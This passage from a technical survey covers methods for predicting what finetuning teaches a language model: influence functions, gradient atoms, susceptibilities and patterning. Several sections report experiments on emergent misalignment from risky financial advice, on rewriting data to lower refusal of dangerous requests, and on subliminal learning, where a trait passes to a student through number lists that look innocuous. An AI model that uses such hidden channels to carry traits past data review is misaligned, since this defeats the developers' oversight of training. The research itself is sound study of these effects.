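| Yelp (business reviews) | 39 | 88.23% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 9.6 | 89.49% |

Computing the kernel for Yelp took about four minutes, and finetuning took almost 13 hours. But the four datasets differ in many ways, and the condition number was much less useful for choosing which matrices to adapt. On IMDb it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 across four choices of matrices, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that such comparisons are fair only between adapters of the same type and size. Even a reliable condition number would indicate only how well a model is likely to learn its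 new task, not what else it will learn, which a developer worried about side effects needs to know.

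## Influence functions and decomposed training gradients

A developer worried about side effects needs to know which parts of a dataset would cause them. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributes to any behaviour that a researcher can express as a number, such as the log-probability of refusing a request. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how much a single data point can change an estimate. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) credits Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang with bringing it to deep learning in 2017. Roger Grosse and colleagues applied it to large language models in 2023.

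### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss on N examples. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(average loss) + ε·L(z)

At the new minimum, the gradient of this sum must be zero. The extra term adds ε·∇L(z) to the gradient. The weights also move by some amount Δθ, which adds H·Δθ, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. The two additions have to cancel:

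H·Δθ + ε·∇L(z) = 0, so Δθ = −ε·H⁻¹·∇L(z)

A behaviour f then changes by ∇f·Δθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

I(z, f) = −∇f·H⁻¹·∇L(z)

The minus sign appears because training moves the weights downhill on the example's loss. If f is the log-probability of an answer, a positive influence means that upweighting z makes the answer more likely. Koh and Liang took f to be the loss on a test example, so for them a helpful example has a negative influence. Removing an example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so papers that define influence by removal reverse the sign.

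We can check the estimate's accuracy with a one-parameter model that predicts the same number θ for every input. Its loss is ½(θ − y)², and its training data are 1, 2 and 6. The best θ is the average, 3, and the Hessian is 1. For y = 6, the gradient of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3, so the influence of this example on θ is 3. The formula predicts that removing it will change θ by −3/3 = −1, to 2. The best θ for the remaining data is actually 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimated change is a third too small because the formula assumes an infinitesimal change in the example's weight, and removing one example out of three is a large change. With 1,000 examples, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

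### Approximating the curvature

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Large networks rarely satisfy this. Training usually stops early, and in flat directions H⁻¹ would divide by zero. Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, a relative of Jᵀ·J that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ, the damping, to the curvature in every direction:

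I(z, f) = −∇f·(G + λI)⁻¹·∇L(z)

These repairs change what the formula estimates. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interpret the result as the trained model's response to extra weight on an example, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

G is still far too large to invert. Its block for a single 768 by 3,072 weight matrix has about 5.6 trillion entries. An example's gradient for one matrix is the product δ·aᵀ, where a is the input and δ is the loss derivative. K-FAC, an older approximation, treats a and δ as statistically independent. It therefore requires only the averages of a·aᵀ and δ·δᵀ, two matrices with about 10 million entries in total, and can invert each separately. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one from actual gradients. Both methods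 ignore interactions between layers.

### How the kernel and influence weight directions

The tangent kernel also multiplies one gradient by another, but without an inverse Hessian in between. Singular value decomposition makes the difference visible. It splits the Jacobian into independent directions in parameter space, each with a singular value σ that measures how strongly the outputs change when the weights move that way. The kernel J·Jᵀ gives a direction the weight σ². If the loss is the total squared error, the curvature along that direction is also about σ², so influence gives it the weight

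σ²/(σ² + λ)

For three directions and a damping of 1, the weights are:

| Singular value | Weight in the kernel | Weight in influence | Error removed by training until η·t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.99 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1% |

The kernel weights the first direction 100 times as heavily as the second, while influence weights it only about twice as heavily. According to Lin, the inverse Hessian suppresses the leading directions of the Jacobian, so influence is not directly related to the kernel's top eigenvectors.

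The last column, which assumes a constant kernel, resembles the influence column much more than the kernel column. The kernel describes the first small step, in which the steepest direction dominates. After longer training, the network has fully learned both the steep and the moderately steep directions, so it no longer matters which it learned faster. Influence is therefore the more natural description of a long finetuning run, provided the gradients do not change much during the run.

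### Do influential examples have the relevant property?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence finds the training data that a behaviour depends on. They split a corpus into sentences with some property, such as a grammatical construction, and sentences without it. They trained one GPT-2-style model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. For each test question that only the first model answered correctly, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property. To isolate the property, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one.

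The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right construction. The figure was at most 51% for word order in questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35%. BM25, a search formula based on shared words, found reflexives with 100% precision. It did as well as influence for questions, but worse for the rest.

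Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. For facts, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the sentences that mentioned the facts lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, so it is harder to say which sentences taught them.

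Sindlinger and colleagues also compared three treatments of curvature. GradSim, which ignores curvature and compares gradients directly, as the tangent kernel does, was consistently the weakest. K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties, which suggests that the flatter weighting is better for tracing behaviour to data. But the models were small, and the researchers trained only one for each setting.

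### Does retraining confirm the selection?

The sentences that have the right property may not be the ones that taught the model, so researchers have to remove sentences and retrain to find out which ones matter. Dai and colleagues did this with 15 grammatical phenomena and five models of 67 million parameters. They ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence and used hand-written rules to exclude those that contained the phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same initial weights with the data in the same order.

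For every phenomenon and every model, this lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by only 0.3. For the five phenomena that were common enough to test, removing 60,000 sentences that did contain the phenomenon had a smaller effect than removing the chosen ones. The low precision in some of Sindlinger and colleagues' tests therefore does not prove that the scores were wrong.

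This experiment shows that a group of sentences selected by influence score matters more than a random group. It does not show that the scores predict how large the effect will be, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The drops were also generally largest for phenomena the models had barely learned, where their preferences may be fragile.

Testing the scores of single examples takes many training runs because random variation between runs can hide the effect of one deletion. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that needed 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 to measure the effects of 50 deletions. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose an easier target, the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step and replaying the rest of the run unchanged. They studied methods that follow the training run step by step without assuming that it ends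 at a minimum.

The accuracy of these methods depended heavily on whether they modelled the right optimiser. For Llama 3.2-1B, finetuned on an instruction dataset with AdamW (a variant of Adam), scores that assumed plain gradient steps had rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 with the true effects. Scores derived for AdamW had correlations of 0.28 to 0.67, with the highest at the lowest learning rate. The optimiser also mattered for the two versions of w₁·w₂·x.

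Reinforcement learning adds another complication, because a model's behaviour determines which data it trains on next. In a small grid game, *RL-IF* (2026) compared influence scores with effects measured in 256 retraining runs. The correlation was 0.69 for a method that accounts for the changed future data and 0.54 for TracIn, an established method that does not. The TracIn correlation has a standard error of 0.17, so the first method's advantage is uncertain.

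### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

Developers usually have the more practical aim of changing a behaviour by changing the finetuning data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this with abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They ranked the finetuning examples of four open models by their EK-FAC influence on abstention. They took the 2.5% of examples ranked most helpful and the 2.5% ranked most harmful, then retrained after deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their answers with abstentions.

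Deletion and doubling are the changes that influence is meant to predict, but their effects were weak and inconsistent. Sometimes abstention moved in the opposite direction to the prediction, and trying other weights did not produce a regular pattern. Rewriting the same examples had much larger effects. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
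|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The results were similar for refusing dangerous requests. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, OLMo2-7B originally had a safety score of 0.841. Deleting or doubling influential examples left it between 0.816 and 0.863. Rewriting the helpful examples to discourage refusal lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631. Rewriting the helpful examples to encourage refusal lowered the model's score on harmless requests that only sound dangerous from 0.516 to 0.252.

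The rewriting experiment tests whether influence finds good places to intervene. Luo and colleagues point out that it does not test the influence estimate itself, because a new answer has a new gradient. The one-step formula for language models has separate kernel and error terms, which suggests why these two tests can give different results. Rewriting keeps the prompt, which is related to the behaviour, and changes what the example teaches about it. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new answers, the examples first scored as harmful were scored as helpful. A Bayesian estimate of influence, which needs no inverse Hessian, also gave the rewritten answers higher scores.

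In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee got equally discouraging results from deleting training documents. They finetuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 documents and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting and assuring users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the documents with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Except for refusal, this generally worked no better than removing random documents. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say this less often.

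They also ran a test in which they knew the source of the behaviour. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning on narrowly harmful data, in this case 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Rosser and Lee mixed these with 6,000 harmless conversations and used each method to remove half of the mixture:

| Method of choosing what to remove | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
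|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Similar change in activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe on activations | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model reading each document | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the financial advice than the method based on changes in activations, but left about twice as much misalignment. The simplest approach, having a language model read the data, also worked best here.

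The choice of method matters because different methods rank training examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven finetuned models and five tasks. Scores of the same kind, whether based on gradients, activations or text, agreed moderately with each other but little with scores of other kinds. Examples that produce similar activations therefore need not have similar effects in training.

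Dai and colleagues' removals may have succeeded where the other two groups' failed because Dai and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so the models could learn grammar only from the corpus. The other two groups finetuned models that had already learned a great deal. Rosser and Lee suspect that their finetuning mostly brought out an assistant persona, with its habits, that the model had acquired earlier. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviours, which supports this explanation. If almost any document can bring out a behaviour, removing the most influential ones leaves plenty of others to do so. Influence functions can miss this redundancy because they score examples one at a time.

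### Gradient Atoms

Influence functions also require researchers to choose a behaviour in advance, so they are little help with side effects that nobody has thought of. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, instead looks for patterns in the training gradients. The method resembles L3D but uses gradients of the training loss.

Rosser used Gemma-3 4B, finetuned with LoRA on 5,000 instructions and responses covering many tasks. The method has five steps:

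1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each document with respect to the 2.2 million LoRA parameters.
2. Keep the part of each gradient that lies along the main EK-FAC directions, 50 for each of the 136 trained modules, and divide each entry by the square root of the curvature there.
3. Scale each result to length 1 and learn 500 directions, called atoms, such that a few of them are enough to approximate any one document's gradient.
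4. Score each atom's coherence, which is the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that use it most.
5. Convert atoms back into changes to the LoRA weights and test what they do.

The second step divides each gradient by the square root of the curvature, so the dot product of two divided gradients contains the full inverse curvature, as the influence formula does. Apart from the rescaling to length 1, the atoms therefore group documents by their influence on one another rather than by their entries in the tangent kernel.

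Five of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5. Rosser identified them from their top documents as short factual answers, grammar editing, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. Another 38 had a coherence between 0.1 and 0.5, and the remaining 457 were below 0.1. The clearest atoms grouped documents by type of task rather than by topic, separating arithmetic from code but not science from history.

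Rosser then moved the weights along five atoms, in both directions and with five step sizes. The table gives the highest and lowest rates of each behaviour across those ten settings:

| Atom | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
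| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is impressive, because the method had no labels for this behaviour. The reductions are weaker evidence, because a large enough change to the weights can damage many behaviours, and the model did become incoherent at the largest steps along the yes/no atom. Rosser reports no comparison with random directions of the same length, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the atoms. The bulleted-list atom had one of the lowest coherence scores among the 43 atoms that scored above 0.1, so this score is a poor guide to which atoms control a behaviour.

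### Reading a dataset through its atoms

Each document's gradient is approximately a weighted sum of atoms, so a readable account of what a dataset teaches would have to add up each atom's coefficients over all documents. After undoing the rescaling, each total would give that atom's share of the dataset's first training step. Rosser did not calculate these totals, and the gradients came from the model after finetuning. At the end of successful training, the documents' gradients nearly sum to zero, so the atoms show the directions in which groups of documents would still move the model's weights, rather than how far finetuning had moved the model in each direction. Forecasting the effect of finetuning would require gradients from the model before finetuning.

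The labels are a further limitation because they describe each atom's top documents, while a developer wants to know what training on those documents will do elsewhere. Rosser named the atoms by reading these documents, and someone who sorted the dataset by task would probably arrive at many of the same names. In Anthropic's case, a developer could not have predicted dishonesty from an atom labelled "business skills". Moving the weights along an atom and observing the model on unrelated prompts could reveal such effects. In a small example from Rosser's results, moving one way along the atom for missing input made the model reply "Okay." to incomplete requests, and moving the other way made it wordier in general, which suggests that the atom controls more than its label describes.

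## How a network's parts respond to shifts in the data

Influence functions and gradient atoms relate training data to a model's outputs, but a developer might also want to know which parts of the network the data would affect. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities, which measure how a chosen part, such as one attention head, responds when a token in a given context becomes slightly more common in the training data.

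### Measuring a susceptibility

The method begins by sampling many settings of the weights near the trained ones, w\*. The probability of drawing the setting w is proportional to

e^(−nβ·L(w) − ½·γ·‖w − w\*‖²)

where L is the average loss on the data. The constant nβ controls how strongly the sampling avoids settings with a high loss, and γ controls how strongly it keeps to the neighbourhood of w\*. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent plus random noise at every step.

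The researchers compare two quantities across the samples. One is φ, the rise in the average loss when only the chosen head's weights move and all others keep their trained values. The other is ℓ − L, where ℓ is the loss on one token in its context. The susceptibility is minus their covariance:

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over all tokens before interpreting the sign. A negative value for a token then means that changes to the head that make the model worse overall also tend to make that token less likely, so the head seems to help predict it. A positive value means that such changes tend to make the token more likely, so the head seems to suppress it.

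The formula involves no change to the data, yet it equals a first-order response to such a change. Suppose a fraction h of the data shifts to the chosen token. The average loss of each setting becomes L + h·(ℓ − L), which multiplies the setting's probability by

e^(−nβ·h·(ℓ − L)) ≈ 1 − nβ·h·(ℓ − L)

Settings that do badly on the token become rarer. If those settings also have a high φ, the average of φ falls. To first order, the average changes by −nβ·h·Cov[φ, ℓ − L], and dividing that change by nβ·h gives χ.

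For example, suppose there are only two settings, equally likely. One has φ = 1 and ℓ − L = 0, and the other has φ = 3 and ℓ − L = 2. The covariance is 1, so χ = −1. With nβ·h = 0.1, the formula gives a drop in the average of φ from 2 to 1.9, and the exact result is 1.9003. If φ were the loss on a second example, χ would be a Bayesian version of an influence function.

The idea comes from physics. Elliott and Murfet (2026) demonstrate it in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* on a simulated magnet, a grid of spins that tend to align with their neighbours. They divided the grid with a wall that had one small gap. At a moderate temperature, a spin in the left half covaried over 25 times as strongly with the left half's total as with the right half's, so the covariances alone revealed the wall. Near the temperature at which the whole magnet becomes ordered, the ratio fell towards 1 and the wall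 became almost undetectable. The constants nβ and γ may matter as much in a neural network as temperature does in the magnet, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood.

### The local learning coefficient

The average of φ is closely related to the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain a solution. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The settings near w\* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w\* fill a volume that shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks.

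The network w₁·w₂·x, trained to output 2 at x = 1, has two weights, but any pair whose product is 2 fits equally well. Near any such pair, the settings with a loss below ε form a thin strip along the curve w₁·w₂ = 2, with a width proportional to √ε. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is therefore ½. If the data fixed both weights, it would be 1. In general, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to the LLC, and directions that do not affect the loss add nothing.

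Researchers estimate the LLC from the same kind of samples:

λ ≈ nβ·(average loss of the samples − loss at w\*)

When only one head's weights vary, the quantity in brackets is the average of φ. A head's susceptibility is therefore proportional to the rate at which its estimated LLC changes as the data shift towards a token.

### The induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 attention heads. They calculated the susceptibility of every head to 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then used principal component analysis to look for the main patterns in the results.

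The first component was similar for all heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. It explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from all the others. This circuit continues repeated sequences. For example, if "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". The second component also paired these heads with the repeated sequences in the data.

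The same separation appeared in all four training runs that the researchers examined. The analysis did not use information about which heads belonged together, but the circuit was already known from earlier experiments that disabled heads, so the result shows that susceptibilities can recover a known structure. An unknown structure would be harder to recognise in a component that explains so little of the variance.

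### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. For each of 780,000 tokens, they computed a list of susceptibilities, one per attention head. They found 510 clusters of tokens whose lists were more similar to each other than to those of other tokens.

The clusters often reflect a token's role more than its identity. An asterisk that means multiplication falls into different clusters from one that marks italics. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described over 90% of the tokens. The clusters also remained coherent when the researchers recalculated the susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for clusters again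 in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358, perhaps because sampling is harder with more parameters.

Gordon and colleagues then compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features. A cluster counted as matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens and mostly inactive on those of other clusters. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

Activations and responses to data often group the same tokens, which counts against a strong version of the claim that they reveal different things. This overlap makes sense if both reflect regularities in the training text. Gordon and colleagues show mathematically that tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. A network also needs activations that distinguish those contexts to predict the tokens.

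However, the features came from Pythia-70M, a different model trained on the same text. The matches could therefore come from the shared text, even if the two models used it differently. The unmatched clusters are equally weak evidence that susceptibilities find things that SAEs miss. Each token belongs to at most one cluster but can activate several features, so Gordon and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the match rate.

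A labelled list of clusters may therefore add little to a labelled list of features. The additional information is in the susceptibilities, which predict how each head would respond if the data contained more of a given kind of token. Testing these predictions requires changing the data and retraining the network.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the calculation. They begin with a desired change in the network and look for the change in data that would produce it. Let χ be the response matrix, with a row for each quantity of interest and a column for each training example. If dh is a small change in the examples' weights, the quantities change by approximately

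dμ = χ·dh

Many reweightings can give the same dμ. The smallest is

dh = χ⁺·dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square. Suppose one quantity responds to two examples with strengths 3 and 4, and the target is an increase of 1. The smallest reweighting is (0.12, 0.16), since 3·0.12 + 4·0.16 = 1.

Wang and Murfet first used this to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They multiplied the training loss on the tokens most associated with the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each factor. A factor of 0 almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. With a factor of 4, it formed sooner, and the models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This is a fairly easy test, because one would expect a model not to learn to continue repeated sequences if doing so doesn't reduce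 its loss.

### Two algorithms for matching brackets

The bracket task is harder, because the training data do not favour either algorithm in any obvious way. A small transformer has to classify sequences of brackets as correct or incorrect. One possible algorithm, Nested, checks that every bracket closes properly. The other, Equal-Count, only checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The training data leave out all sequences on which they disagree:

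| Sequence | Nested | Equal-Count | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | correct | correct | yes |
| `((()` | incorrect | incorrect | yes |
| `))((` | incorrect | correct | no |

Both algorithms therefore get every training example right. Researchers find out which one a model has learned by testing it on the omitted sequences, where Nested scores 1 and Equal-Count scores 0.

Singular learning theory suggests how to influence the choice. If two solutions A and B fit n examples equally well, the Bayesian odds in favour of A are roughly

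n^(λ_B − λ_A)

With 10,000 examples, if two solutions' LLCs differ by ½, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of the one with the lower LLC. So data that raise one algorithm's LLC should make training more likely to find the other.

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and looked for training sequences that affected the LLCs of the two algorithms very differently. They found two types, "almost nested" and "almost equal". Almost nested sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and their susceptibilities suggested that adding more of them would raise the LLC of Nested. Almost equal sequences have two extra opening or two extra closing brackets and tend to close brackets before opening them. Adding more of these should raise the LLC of Equal-Count. Both algorithms reject both types, so adding them gives no direct evidence for either.

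The researchers generated more sequences of each type, created two modified datasets, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data:

| Training data | Predicted effect | Measured effect on the LLCs | Average score on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Favours Equal-Count | Rises for Nested, barely changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
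| More "almost equal" | Favours Nested | Falls for both, but much more for Nested | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The other change was supposed to raise the LLC of Equal-Count. Instead it lowered the LLC of Nested even further, so it still worked in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order prediction.

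The experiment shows that susceptibilities can identify data that alter how a model generalises, even when training accuracy does not reveal the difference. But the researchers generated new sequences from a description of the two types and did not apply the exact weights from the formula. A comparison with extra sequences chosen another way would show more clearly how much the susceptibilities contributed.

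### Sampling and gradient descent

Susceptibilities describe many sampled settings of the weights, whereas gradient descent produces only one. Gradient descent may tend to find the solutions that Bayesian sampling favours, but Wang and Murfet acknowledge that this is only a hypothesis. Their retraining results support it for small models.

Gradient steps change the output of the network (u + v)·x twice as fast as that of w·x. But at x = 1, with a squared-error loss, nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the variances of their sampled outputs are almost the same, at 1/100.5 for (u + v)·x and 1/101 for w·x. Sampling mostly reflects which settings fit the data, rather than how quickly training would reach them. Susceptibilities should therefore predict the outcome of a long training run better than the effect of its first steps.

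The sampling can also go wrong in practice. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested it on Pythia-1B. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. When the pull towards the trained weights was made strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull.

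Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. The loss there was so close to quadratic that ordinary curvature explained almost all of the LLC estimate. On artificial bracket sequences, ranking the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward layers by LLC gave an order similar to ranking them by the effect of disabling them, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text with brackets, the correlation was only 0.16.

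A more direct check would be to continue training the measured model and observe how it changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) did this with small transformers that learn modular addition, though it changed the optimiser instead of the data. Tripling the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) for 200 steps had a highly repeatable effect on a given snapshot. Fifteen measurements of the snapshot's weights, activations and gradients helped predict this effect within a training run, but they did not reliably identify snapshots from different runs that would respond alike. Susceptibilities were not among the fifteen, so it remains unknown whether they would do better.

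### Larger models and larger shifts

Patterning had been shown to work only in tiny models until *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training, and they tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted ones. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the better answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons and the plainer style in Hard ones.

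The researchers measured how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected the losses on RM-Bench. They then calculated weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, and trained the reward model again from its original starting point. One version used three losses as its targets, and another used fifteen, with separate targets for subjects such as code and mathematics. The table gives average accuracies over five training runs:

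| Test | Original data | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 (a separate benchmark) | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

As a side effect, the version with three targets lowered Easy accuracy by 44 percentage points on harmless questions that only sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues suspected 2,112 training comparisons in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal, because their average weight had dropped to 0.27. Resetting these weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13 points, which confirmed that the low weights caused most of it.

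Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, but the resulting weights could be reused. With three targets, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain was only 2.8 points in a Llama model.

This experiment answers the objection about size for patterning, but not for the study of a network's parts, where the evidence still comes from much smaller models. It targeted benchmark losses, so it resembles an application of influence functions more than the work on attention heads.

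The experiment also went far beyond small shifts. The changes in loss the formula required were about as large as the losses themselves, and 5.3% of the weights in the three-target version were negative, which the researchers handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. In the example with two settings, the formula also becomes less accurate when nβ·h rises from 0.1 to 1. It predicts that the average of φ will fall from 2 to 1, but the average falls only to 1.24, so the formula gets the direction right but overstates the drop. Wang and colleagues use the theory only for the direction of the reweighting. They chose its strength by trying several values and checking the results on both benchmarks, so the accuracies in the table may be somewhat optimistic.

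## How far ahead a first-order description can predict

In the reward-model experiment, a first-order formula gave a useful direction for changing the data but not a reliable size for the change. Forecasting a finetuning run is harder, because a run can take thousands of steps and the gradients may change during it. Still, a calculation at the starting weights is enough to explain one strange effect of finetuning.

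### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) introduced this effect. One language model, the teacher, has some trait, such as an obsession with cats. It generates data with no visible connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. Finetuning a second model, the student, on these numbers often gives it the trait. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but not when the teacher and student had different base models.

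Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For a preference for wolves, the procedure is as follows:

1. Instruct the teacher to love wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. Finetune the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about wolves.
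4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "wolf".

Before finetuning, 8.9% of the answers contained "wolf". After finetuning with a LoRA adapter of rank 32, 50.4% did. (The count includes some wolverines.)

### Why imitation transfers the trait

Suppose the teacher learned its trait through one small gradient step on a loss L, such as the loss on texts about loving wolves. If g is the gradient of L at the shared starting weights θ, the teacher's weights are now θ − a·g, where a is a small positive number. The student still has weights θ and trains with a squared-error loss to match the teacher's outputs on number prompts. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs on those prompts.

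1. The teacher's step changed its outputs on the number prompts by about −a·J·g.
2. The student's outputs therefore differ from the teacher's by a·J·g, which is the student's error.
3. A gradient step on this error moves the student's weights by −η·Jᵀ·(a·J·g).
4. The student's own value of L changes by the dot product of g with this movement, which is

−η·a·|J·g|²

The constants η and a are positive and a square is never negative, so to first order the step cannot raise the student's loss on the trait. It lowers that loss whenever the teacher's step changed the teacher's outputs on the number prompts. In a language model, the softmax weights some parts of the square more than others but cannot change the sign.

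A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this works. Its score for "wolf" as a favourite animal is u, and its score for "7" as the next number is u + v. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. One training step towards "wolf" raises the teacher's u to 0.1, which also raises its score for "7" to 0.1. The student trains only on the number prompt, with a target of 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, its first step raises both u and v by 0.01, so its score for "wolf" rises to 0.01. If training continues until the student matches the teacher on the number prompt, both of its weights reach 0.05, and its score for "wolf" is half the teacher's.

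Suppose the student instead comes from a different base model, in which the score for "7" is v − u. Its outputs before training are the same, but the same data lower u to −0.01, so its preference for wolves decreases. In the general formula, one factor J·g would come from the teacher and the other from the student, and their product could be positive or negative.

Someone who read the training data would see the same target of 0.1 in both cases. In Rosser and Lee's experiment, having a language model read every document was the best way to find risky financial advice, but the model would find nothing suspicious in a list of numbers. The effect depends on the kernel entries that connect number prompts with questions about animals, and computing those entries requires the student's gradients.

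### Where the explanation falls short

The derivation gives the sign of the effect but not its size. It also assumes the teacher's weights have changed, but the teacher that loves wolves has the same weights as the student, plus an instruction. The derivation applies to this teacher only as far as the instruction acts like a small change in the weights.

Nief and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on the rank of the adapter and on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The table gives the share of answers containing "wolf" after finetuning with Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen:

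| LoRA rank | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 19.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 15.5% |

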